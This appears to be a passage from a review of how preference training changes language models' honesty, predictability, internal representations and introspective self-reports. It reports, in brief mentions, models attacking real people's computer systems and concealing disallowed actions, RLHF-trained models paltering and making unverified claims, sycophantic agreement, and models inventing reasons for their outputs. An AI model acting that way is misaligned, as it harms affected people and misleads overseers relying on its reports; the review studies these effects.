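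*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague qualifiers) and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements). Unverified claims make a model sound surer than it should, and weasel words make it hard to tell how sure it is, so the model's wording became a worse guide to what it knew even though evaluators were more satisfied.

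### Character as a guide to behaviour

People can often predict what a cautious colleague will do without asking for reasons. If preference training gave a model an equally stable character, users could predict its behavior in the same way, and they would learn what to expect from the developer's published principles.

Models are fairly consistent when they answer the same question repeatedly. Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew Gemma 3 27B's most common answer to each question would close 91% of the gap to perfect prediction, while the model's explanations closed 35%. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 78% and 36%. Most of what readers failed to predict was therefore consistent behavior that the explanations did not convey, rather than random variation.

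Moral dilemmas are a harder test, because they involve the values that character training is supposed to shape. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so a reader who took the stated principle as part of the model's character would have made the wrong prediction. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Predictors did worse on the dilemmas with explanations from Gemma 3 12B, one of the smaller models, than without them.

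Anthropic has put more effort than most into training a character, but its interpretability team is cautious about the results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These remarks cover more than preference training and summarise the team's experience rather than one experiment, but they come from people who can examine both the training and the model. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, which no one would have predicted from the character their developers describe.

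A trained character is most useful for predicting behaviour in situations like those in training, where users could also learn what to expect from experience. A bank can use the published principles to guess how a model will treat an unusual application, but it would have to test that guess on similar applications before relying on it.

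## What changes inside the model and whether it becomes easier to read

If a bank could trace how its model turns an application into a refusal, it would depend less on the model's explanations and on guesses from published principles. Preference training changes the network's weights, which could make its computation easier or harder to trace, but the training does not reward traceability. To find out which happens, researchers first need to know what the training changes. Most of their comparisons cover post-training as a whole, not just preference training, because few developers release intermediate checkpoints.

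According to the influential "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style in which to answer. Laubrock (2026) tests this hypothesis in *Represented but misread*. One piece of evidence for it is that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can get a base model to behave much like a finished assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a preference-trained model represents things in nearly the same way as its base model, and only the readout, the step from those representations to an answer, is new.

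Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training had altered almost every part of the network, but the changes were small. It changed all 291 arrays of weights in Llama 3.1 8B and all but two of the 339 in Qwen2.5 7B. The cosine similarity between old and new weights averaged more than 0.99 in every model, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The size of the change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights in Mistral 7B to 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Further pretraining on code had changed a version of Qwen2.5 7B much more, lowering the similarity to about 0.64.

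Small changes to weights can have large effects on answers, as the difference between a base model and a chat assistant shows. A proper test of the hypothesis must compare a model's internal representations with its answers.

### What models represent and what they answer

Laubrock asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. This is a good test because the right answer is known and the evidence is in the text, so a model cannot fail merely because it never learned some fact. Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probable the model made the word for "AI" than the word for "human".

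The results are in d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology. It depends on how often a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text. If this happens 50% of the time, d′ is 0, and if it happens 76% of the time, d′ is 1. A negative value means the judge tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general leaning towards "human" cannot produce a negative value, since it shifts the scores of all texts alike.

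Linear probes separated the AI texts from the human ones well. Two thirds of the way through the networks, their median d′ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. This means they ranked an AI text above a human one about 83%, 97% and more than 99% of the time. The task did not require deep understanding, because a classifier using only word frequencies did at least as well.

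The models' own answers hardly reflected this information. Many scores were close to chance and some were well below it. Post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it ranked the AI text higher only about 24% of the time. (In most conditions, a model's more probable answer was the same for nearly every text, so the scores describe which way it leaned and not how often it was wrong.)

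Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt before and after post-training, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall across the six model families was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Starting from chance, a fall of that size would reduce the share of correct rankings from 50% to about 40%. The largest fall was for Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68, which reduced its correct rankings from 88% to 68%. The results depended a good deal on the prompt's wording. The average fall over three wordings was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

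Preference training does not seem to be the main cause. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, which have public checkpoints from each training stage, the change mostly came during SFT where it could be dated. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and was −0.46 after DPO. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT, then stayed near zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage. On the newspaper segments, OLMo 3 Instruct fell from 0.60 to −0.28 after SFT. The one clear exception was OLMo 3 Instruct on the chat messages, where d′ was −0.09 after SFT and −0.30 after DPO. Someone who compared only the base and finished models would probably have attributed to preference training a change that SFT had already produced.

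The models seem to have relied on the wrong clues. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a wider vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests, but could not test, that the models associate AI writing with a stiff, formal style that is now outdated. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, but it also helped the base models, so the post-trained models still did worse than the base models.

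Post-training also changed how strongly the models reacted to being told what share of the texts came from AI. When a judge is told 80% rather than 20%, its odds of answering "AI" should ideally be 16 times higher. The base models' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. However, the size of the effect depended on the wording, and these models gave more extreme odds in general.

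Post-training helped on another question, in which Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. The table gives d′, which has a maximum of 4.54 with this number of statements. A dash means the developer released no checkpoint after SFT.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answer, base model | Answer after SFT | Answer, finished model |
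|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

Probes could read the truth of the statements perfectly in every base model, yet the Apertus base model leaned towards "true" more for false statements than for true ones. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" offers a likely reason. Applied to the negated statements, it got them backwards in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. The general sense of truth in these base models apparently tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the negation. SFT repaired the answers, and the later stages added nothing. (The Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False" at all, so their low scores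 are less reliable.)

The evidence so far supports the hypothesis fairly well. The networks already contained the information, and post-training changed whether their answers reflected it, for better or worse.

### Where the change sits

To find which layers SFT had damaged, Laubrock built hybrids of the base and SFT checkpoints, with the lower layers of one and the upper layers of the other. An Apertus hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 SFT layers scored 0.59 on the textbook summaries, slightly better than the base model's 0.43. A hybrid with 8 SFT layers below 24 base layers scored −0.50. The damage therefore came from the early layers, whereas one would expect a change in the last few if post-training altered only how the model words its answers. The second hybrid also did worse than the SFT model, which scored −0.04, so mixing checkpoints must itself affect the score.

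Replacing the Apertus base model's activations for the text with the SFT version's, halfway through the network, left its score at 0.43. Replacing its activations for the question and the answer cue, which came after the text, lowered the score to −0.42. By this depth, the two versions' representations of the text were interchangeable for this judgment, but the versions used the text differently when they processed the question.

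The division was less clean in the lower layers of Apertus, where the activations for the text carried part of the difference up to layer 12. In OLMo 2, they carried none at any depth. The results for negated statements are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Replacing only the OLMo 2 base model's layer 12 activations for the statement with the SFT version's produced 82% of SFT's improvement in the answers, even though all later layers were still the base model's. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated sentence, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved representation. The figure was between 19% and 45% in the other three models that Laubrock traced.

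Laubrock calls this partial support for the hypothesis, and that assessment seems right. The models kept most of what they represented about a text, but the changes extended to the early layers and sometimes to the representation itself.

Training examples can set the direction of the readout, as one experiment showed. Laubrock trained one copy of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and another on the same conversations plus about 2,000 news texts with correct labels for authorship. On the newspaper segments, d′ was 2.18 with the labels and −0.06 without them. It was 1.39 and −0.12 on the textbook summaries, and −0.58 and 0.04 on the chat messages. The labels lowered d′ on chat because the clues that give away AI news are misleading there. Probes could still separate the chat messages about as well as before.

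Real SFT data might work the same way. The data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and a search found none asking whether a text came from an AI. However, the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in the official SFT model, so the cause of that decline is still unknown. The experiment also used imitation, and training on preference pairs might have different effects.

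Post-training can also strengthen something the base model already does. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied factual questions that a model answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer. They traced the user's opinion through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small group of heads picks up the opinion several layers before other heads retrieve an answer, and the opinion then biases what those later heads retrieve. The team replaced the output of four early heads with their output from a prompt without an opinion. In cases where the model had always agreed with the user, this reduced agreement to 13.5%.

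Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the post-trained model were also among the ten strongest in the base model. But the top ten had more than twice as much effect after post-training, averaging 0.116 compared with 0.051, on a scale where 1 means that changing a single head fully restores the original answer. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers barely changed. Preference training is an obvious candidate for the cause if judges like answers that agree with them, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because it compares only one pair of models, before and after all of post-training.

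Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether a model's late layers still work when the early layers come from another version of the model. The experiment cut five pairs of base and post-trained models at about 60% of their depth and combined the halves in all four ways. Where the two versions chose different next words, Zhou measured how strongly each combination favoured the post-trained model's choice over the base model's. Switching to the post-trained late layers raised this margin by 0.76 logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities) with the base model's early layers, and by 2.44 with the post-trained model's. The late layers therefore depended heavily on the early layers they had trained with. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers worked about equally well with either set of early layers.

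Zhou then trained two groups of models to produce the same responses to different cues. For example, one group learned to write an answer backwards when an ordinary instruction asked for it, and the other learned to do so when it saw a made-up code. The models that learned codes depended more on their own early layers in all six comparisons. Models trained on the same responses can therefore divide the computation differently inside the network, which makes this a real counterpart to the two networks that explain 47 plus 38 identically but compute it differently.

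*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes a stronger claim about where the changes occur. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the base model towards the answers people had preferred in 80 comparisons. The effect peaked around layer 8, in the middle of the network, and four main directions of variation reproduced nearly all of it.

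This is weak evidence about preference training because the paper describes the Instruct model as a product of SFT. Copying a layer's activations also carries over the effects of all earlier layers, so the peak shows where the difference has an effect, not where it arises. A regression also selected layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, meaning that larger differences between the models' activations there were associated with smaller gains. Wang found that post-training changes weights almost everywhere, including in the 1B model that Chaudhury used.

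### Whether the result is easier to read

Post-training made models somewhat harder to read with probes, a common tool. Laubrock applied probes trained on a base model to the finished model, and vice versa. On activations for the text, the transferred probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth, though many were so close to perfect that the test could hardly have detected a loss. At the last position in the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In four of the six model families, new probes trained on the finished model also did worse at this position than the base model's probes, on at least one set of texts. An engineer using a probe to monitor a base model's decisions would need to train another after post-training, and it might not work as well.

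By contrast, an early paper, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), reported that DPO made GPT-2 and Llama 2 more monosemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to a single concept. Researchers much prefer such units, but many units in a network respond to several unrelated concepts. In a loan model, for example, one unit might become active for both late payments and Scottish place names.

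Examining every unit would take far too long, so they used two proxies. The one for GPT-2 multiplies the size of a unit's incoming weights, ‖W‖, by its bias b, a constant that the unit adds to its input. In a simplified mathematical case with n mutually exclusive features,

b‖W‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The product is 0.33 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a higher value suggests that the units have fewer features to share. After DPO, the product rose in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models and fell in the later layers. The team examined only 100 units per layer because most of the weights had barely changed.

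Llama 2 has no bias terms, so the measure for this model was how much its activations differed between texts, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. DPO made the activations for 1,000 texts less alike, though again the effect was smaller in the later layers. Part of this effect disappeared with more training.

Neither proxy requires researchers to identify what a unit responds to. The formula for the first proxy holds in a simplified case but may not hold in a real network. Yan and colleagues themselves found that this proxy did not rank larger and smaller models consistently.

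The second measure can give a perfect score even when no unit is monosemantic. Suppose a network has two units. A text about debts gives them the values 1 and 0, and a text about the weather gives 0 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0, and each unit responds to one topic. If the debt text instead gives 1 and 1, and the weather text gives 1 and −1, the similarity is still 0, but both units respond to both topics. DPO could therefore have made the texts easier to tell apart without making any unit easier to interpret. The texts also came from the datasets used for DPO training, so some increase in the differences between their activations is unsurprising.

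### Six methods compared

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small models with DPO, GRPO, PPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm usually associated with RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO without the frozen reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

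The team then trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the difference between their activations. The table gives the best layer's probe accuracy in percent.

| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
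| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

Preference training has no single effect on how easily a probe can separate the two kinds of answer. KTO and GRPO made them easier to separate in all three models, PPO and SimPO made almost no difference, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen.

The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, although the paper calls them "base". The results therefore describe an extra round of training, as with the Llama models that Ferreira and colleagues trained, rather than the usual step from SFT to preference training. The extra round was also light, since it made one pass through the data and trained only small matrices added to the attention layers. On a general test of chat quality scored out of 10, only ORPO changed any model's score by more than 0.3 points. PPO and SimPO may have changed little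 inside the models because they had little effect overall.

ORPO, by contrast, cut Llama's score on that test from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, so its weaker probe results may come from a damaged model and have little to do with its objective.

Some of the differences between training methods may also come from the data, because Sinha and colleagues took the answers for each probe from the version of the dataset that went with the training method. DPO and SimPO shared a version and still gave different results, as did PPO and GRPO, so the data can't explain every difference. But KTO had its own version, so its improvement, the largest in the table, is the hardest to interpret.

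The results from sparse autoencoders were less consistent. Those for Llama seem to support the paper's claim that preference training makes activations harder for autoencoders to reconstruct. The autoencoder captured 93% of the variation in the starting model's activations, but only 71% after KTO and 80% after ORPO. In Qwen, however, the figure rose from 94% to between 97% and 98% with four of the five methods reported, and in SmolLM3 it barely changed. Even the Llama figures are not directly comparable, because the autoencoder for the starting model used layer 11 and those for KTO and ORPO used layers 24 and 25, where the probes had worked best.

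If the Llama result holds up, KTO made preferences easiest to find with a probe but made the activations as a whole hardest to break into features, so a single measure of readability may not be enough.

Using crosscoders, Sinha and colleagues found that most features survived every method. They report that DPO tended to rotate shared features, so that the same feature pointed in a different direction after training, while ORPO tended to weaken them. They call KTO's changes "constructive" largely because the probes did better after KTO, so the crosscoder analysis isn't independent evidence for the probe results. Between 94% and 97% of the crosscoders' features also never became active, so the whole analysis relies on the remaining 3% to 6%.

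The team tracked one prominent feature per model by its number and did not use features to work out what the models had learned to prefer. Some reported details can't be right, since a dictionary with a stated size of 4,096 can't contain a feature numbered 15132. The broad finding that methods differ is believable because the probe results for KTO and GRPO are consistent across three model families, but the explanations for the differences are much less certain.

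### From a decodable preference to an explained decision

Suppose KTO made it easier for a probe to tell, from a loan model's activations, which of two refusal letters people would prefer. The bank would then know that the model distinguishes letters people like from letters they dislike, but not why it refused the loan, because the probe compares two finished letters and doesn't test anything about the application.

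The network might not use the distinction when it writes, just as the Apertus base model did not use the truth of negated statements in its answers. A property may also be easy to decode because of surface features of the text. In Laubrock's chat messages, a probe on the average of the word representations, taken before the network had processed them, identified AI texts about as well as probes on deep layers. Preferred answers might similarly stand out because they are longer or use more headings. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no interventions to test which components matter for the models' behaviour.

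Interventions like the ones on opinion heads come closer to explaining a model's answers. Chen and colleagues identified which components carried the user's opinion and roughly when it took effect, and they could weaken that effect. Switching off a single head raised the model's accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user had named a wrong answer, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user had not. This could help a developer, or an auditor who wanted to know why an answer had changed.

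But the explanation covers only one kind of pressure. When the user just expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting the user's. The opinion heads also don't explain how the model found the correct answer before the user put any pressure on it.

The same would apply to a loan model even if preference training had changed only how it responds when an applicant pleads for leniency, and engineers had identified every component involved. They could explain why a plea turned a refusal into an approval. They would not learn how the model weighs debts against income, because training had not changed that, and comparing the model before and after training shows only what changed.

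## Whether preference-trained models can report their own internal states

Engineers would need to do much less tracing if a model could report accurately on its own activations. The bank could ask the loan model what it had represented about an applicant and how that led to a refusal. Such a report counts as introspection if it depends on the internal state it describes and not only on text the model has read. A correct report doesn't necessarily meet this standard, since a model that correctly describes itself as a neural network may only be repeating something from its training.

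Experiments on introspection provide the most direct evidence that preference training can make a model more transparent, because one of them found that a simple form of introspection emerges during that training.

### Inserting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised a test in which the researcher knows the right answer, having altered the model's internal state. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed a question:

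h → h + α · v

Here h is the activation, v is the vector for the concept, and α is the strength of the insertion. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The model could not tell from the prompt whether a trial contained an insertion.

To succeed, the model had to report a detection before it named the word. Otherwise it could have started writing about bread and inferred the insertion from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an insertion.

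Lindsey tested whether the inserted vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes. Inserting them while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, did not increase wrong yeses. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that the model wasn't claiming detections just to talk about the inserted concept. The prompt's explanation of the setup mattered more. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

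In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read an unrelated sentence, and prefilled its answer with "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it gave a reason for having thought of it. Its claim about its intention depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was made up.

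### The effect of the preference stage

The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect a concept when none had been inserted, and none did better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same in the open model Gemma 3 27B. The base version claimed a detection in 42.3% of trials without an insertion and in about 40% of trials with one. The finished version made no false claims and detected 38% of insertions on average across 500 concepts, with rates ranging from 0% for silk to 100% for garlic.

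The team tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of training was responsible. The base and SFT checkpoints raised many false alarms and could not distinguish trials with an insertion from trials without one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model detected some of the insertions.

The team then trained copies of the SFT checkpoint in different ways on the same 5,000 comparisons from OLMo's public data. The main score in the table is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. A model that reports a detection in 20% of trials with an insertion and 5% of trials without one scores 15. A model that always answers yes or always answers no scores 0.

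| Training | Detections minus false alarms | Detected and named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 | 5.8 |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |
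| SFT on the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6 |

The copy that imitated only the preferred answers saw the same good examples as the DPO copy, yet it still raised more false alarms than true ones, so the DPO copy's improvement came from contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. It also mattered which answer the judges had preferred, since reversing every pair gave the worst score. Randomly swapping the answers in about half of the pairs gave a score near zero. That is still 12 points better than the SFT checkpoint, but a model could gain those points just by no longer claiming detections.

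The comparisons covered subjects such as code, maths and safety, but had no category for introspection. The model still scored at least 8.3 when any one subject was left out. It scored 14.9 when trained on multilingual comparisons alone and 3.8 when trained on safety comparisons alone. The training did not reward the model for reporting on its activations, so the ability was a by-product. The mathematical argument that preference training rewards only text allows for such by-products, but some people who doubt that this training makes models' decisions more interpretable would not have expected one.

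The effect is also small. After DPO, the model detected and correctly named the concept in 7.0% of trials, compared with 4.6% after SFT on the preferred answers. It mainly got better at judging when to say no. The result also depended on β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The score was 14.4 with β at 0.1 but about zero at 0.5.

DPO accounts for little of Gemma's ability to detect an inserted vector. When the team applied DPO to the base model, the score rose from −2.7 to 4.6 at best, while Google's finished model scored 38.2. The team suspects that Google used further stages or data that the team could not reproduce. It also did not find out why contrasting answers about code or maths should help a model detect the vector.

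### How the model detects an insertion

The team traced the mechanism in the finished Gemma model using a tool, related to the sparse autoencoder, that breaks a layer's computation into features. Normally, features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "No". An inserted vector activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the insertion. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to surprised interjections or changes of topic. Each has little influence, but together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes".

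Several interventions support this account. During an insertion, resetting the main gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In prompts without an insertion, setting the gates to the activity they have during one produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

The team also tested whether certain vectors merely resemble a general direction for "yes" by inserting the difference between two concepts and then its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two insertions could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of the pairs made from easily detected concepts.

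The most important gate responded much more weakly to insertions in base Gemma than in the finished model. Post-training therefore seems to have developed an identifiable mechanism that the model's report depends on, rather than only changing the report's wording. Comparing just these two models can't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the network. When the team made the model begin its answer by saying it had detected a concept, the model named the right one 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%.

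Post-training can also suppress true reports. Post-trained models often deny having thoughts or internal states, and the team suspected that this came from training them to refuse requests. They removed from Gemma's activations the direction that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which other researchers had found to control refusals. At a lower insertion strength, this raised detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, but it also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

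Preference training can also counteract the denial. The team ran DPO on five finished models with about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer said that something in the model plays the role of a feeling, and the rejected answer denied it. All five models got better at detecting inserted vectors, with false alarms close to zero. Training models to prefer emotional language in general mostly added false alarms. The answers a developer chooses to reward can therefore make this kind of self-report more or less accurate. But a model trained on such pairs will also make claims about its feelings that nobody can check, so better detection of inserted vectors is no reason to believe everything else it reports about itself.

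### Detecting an anomaly without knowing what it is

Models detect insertions much more often than they name them, which Lederman and Mahowald (2026) take as a sign that the models may detect something odd and then guess what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even the detection is introspective. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an altered internal state is also an unusual trial, so a model could succeed by responding to anything irregular.

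They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some true detections and very few false ones, but they also frequently reported an injected thought in the new trials. When the prompt offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model with the gates and evidence carriers, also failed this version. The team could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models.

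This fits what researchers know about Gemma's mechanism, whose gates respond to departures from normal activity in many directions, as a general anomaly detector would. Singh and colleagues point out that even a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. Its output would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent that state as its own. They reserve "introspection" for systems that represent their states as their own, and they accept that behaviour alone can't show whether a model does this.

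The bank can leave that question open, because it needs the model's report only to be true and specific enough to use. It also has little need for a model that can tell altered activations from a strange prompt, since nobody alters the model's activations in ordinary use.

Singh and colleagues raise another problem that does matter to the bank. In an earlier study, models seemed to use introspection to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. But a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. When the researchers derived the labels in a way unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. A loan model might likewise report that it "represents this applicant as heavily indebted" just by rereading the application.

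Evidence is mixed on whether models can identify an inserted concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. When it had to pick the concept from a numbered list, its late layers favoured the right answer 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death under the best prompt, but never for cats or bread. Choosing from nine options is much easier than naming a concept unaided, but a model that detected only a disturbance could not have picked out the right concept.

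The same study found that a model can carry a signal that its answer hardly reflects, much as Laubrock's models did with AI-written texts. By default, the model's probability of reporting an insertion was 0.3% when there had been one and 0.2% when there hadn't. The team then decoded the activations at each layer as though it were the last. The signal was strongest around layer 60 of 64, where the probability of "yes" could reach nearly 100% after an insertion, and it dropped sharply in the final two or three layers.

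When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of a correct "yes" rose to 39.9%, and that of a false "yes" to only 0.8%. Other results, however, count against the idea that the document taught the model to look inward. Accuracy with the document was higher when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had altered the model's weights (84%) than when it described the insertion correctly (70%), where guessing would give 50%. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

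Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't say whether preference training caused the signal to weaken before the output. But their results show that a model's "no" is poor evidence that it lacks information about its internal state.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models' reports of how much each factor counted in a decision. A loan officer would rather know how much late payments counted than whether someone had tampered with the model. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. They scored each option by multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding the results, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score.

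Suppose only two attributes matter, and Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 24 − 4 = 20, so Macbeth chooses the first. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices for each character, without showing them the weights.

The paper's "preference-trained" models have little to do with training on human feedback. They learned the tastes of invented characters by imitating the characters' choices, and no judge compared pairs of the models' answers. The "base" models are the ordinary GPT-4o models, which OpenAI had already post-trained. The study therefore tests whether a post-trained model can describe how it decides, but it can't show whether RLHF or DPO helps it do so.

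The team used thousands of new choices to estimate how heavily the models actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the estimated weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what condo buyers like can't explain the result.

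Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75 in both models. People reach about 0.80 at best when they describe their own choices. The extra training also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose tastes they had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. This second improvement is harder to interpret because the models had to choose for those characters from general knowledge. A model that guesses what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal can use the same guess to choose the cereal and to report the weights.

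Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Models trained to make Macbeth's choices may also have learned to describe his preferences, without examining whatever process produces those choices. This may not matter much to a bank, which could ask the model how much weight it gives each factor and check the answers against a few thousand test decisions, as the researchers did. But these weights describe a general policy. If late payments counted only for applicants with high debts, an average weight would misdescribe almost every individual decision.

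### What a model can put into words

A model can report only what reaches the parts of the network that produce its reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a way to find this content. For each word in the vocabulary, the method averages over 1,000 texts to find the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. At any point in a text, the strongest of these directions show which words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

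Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" on this list, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model had therefore used "spider" to reach its answer, and an explanation that mentioned spiders would describe a real step.

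These directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in vectors for concepts like Lindsey's, but almost all of the vectors' effect on what the model reported. When the team changed a concept using only the part of a vector along these directions, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the rest of the vector.

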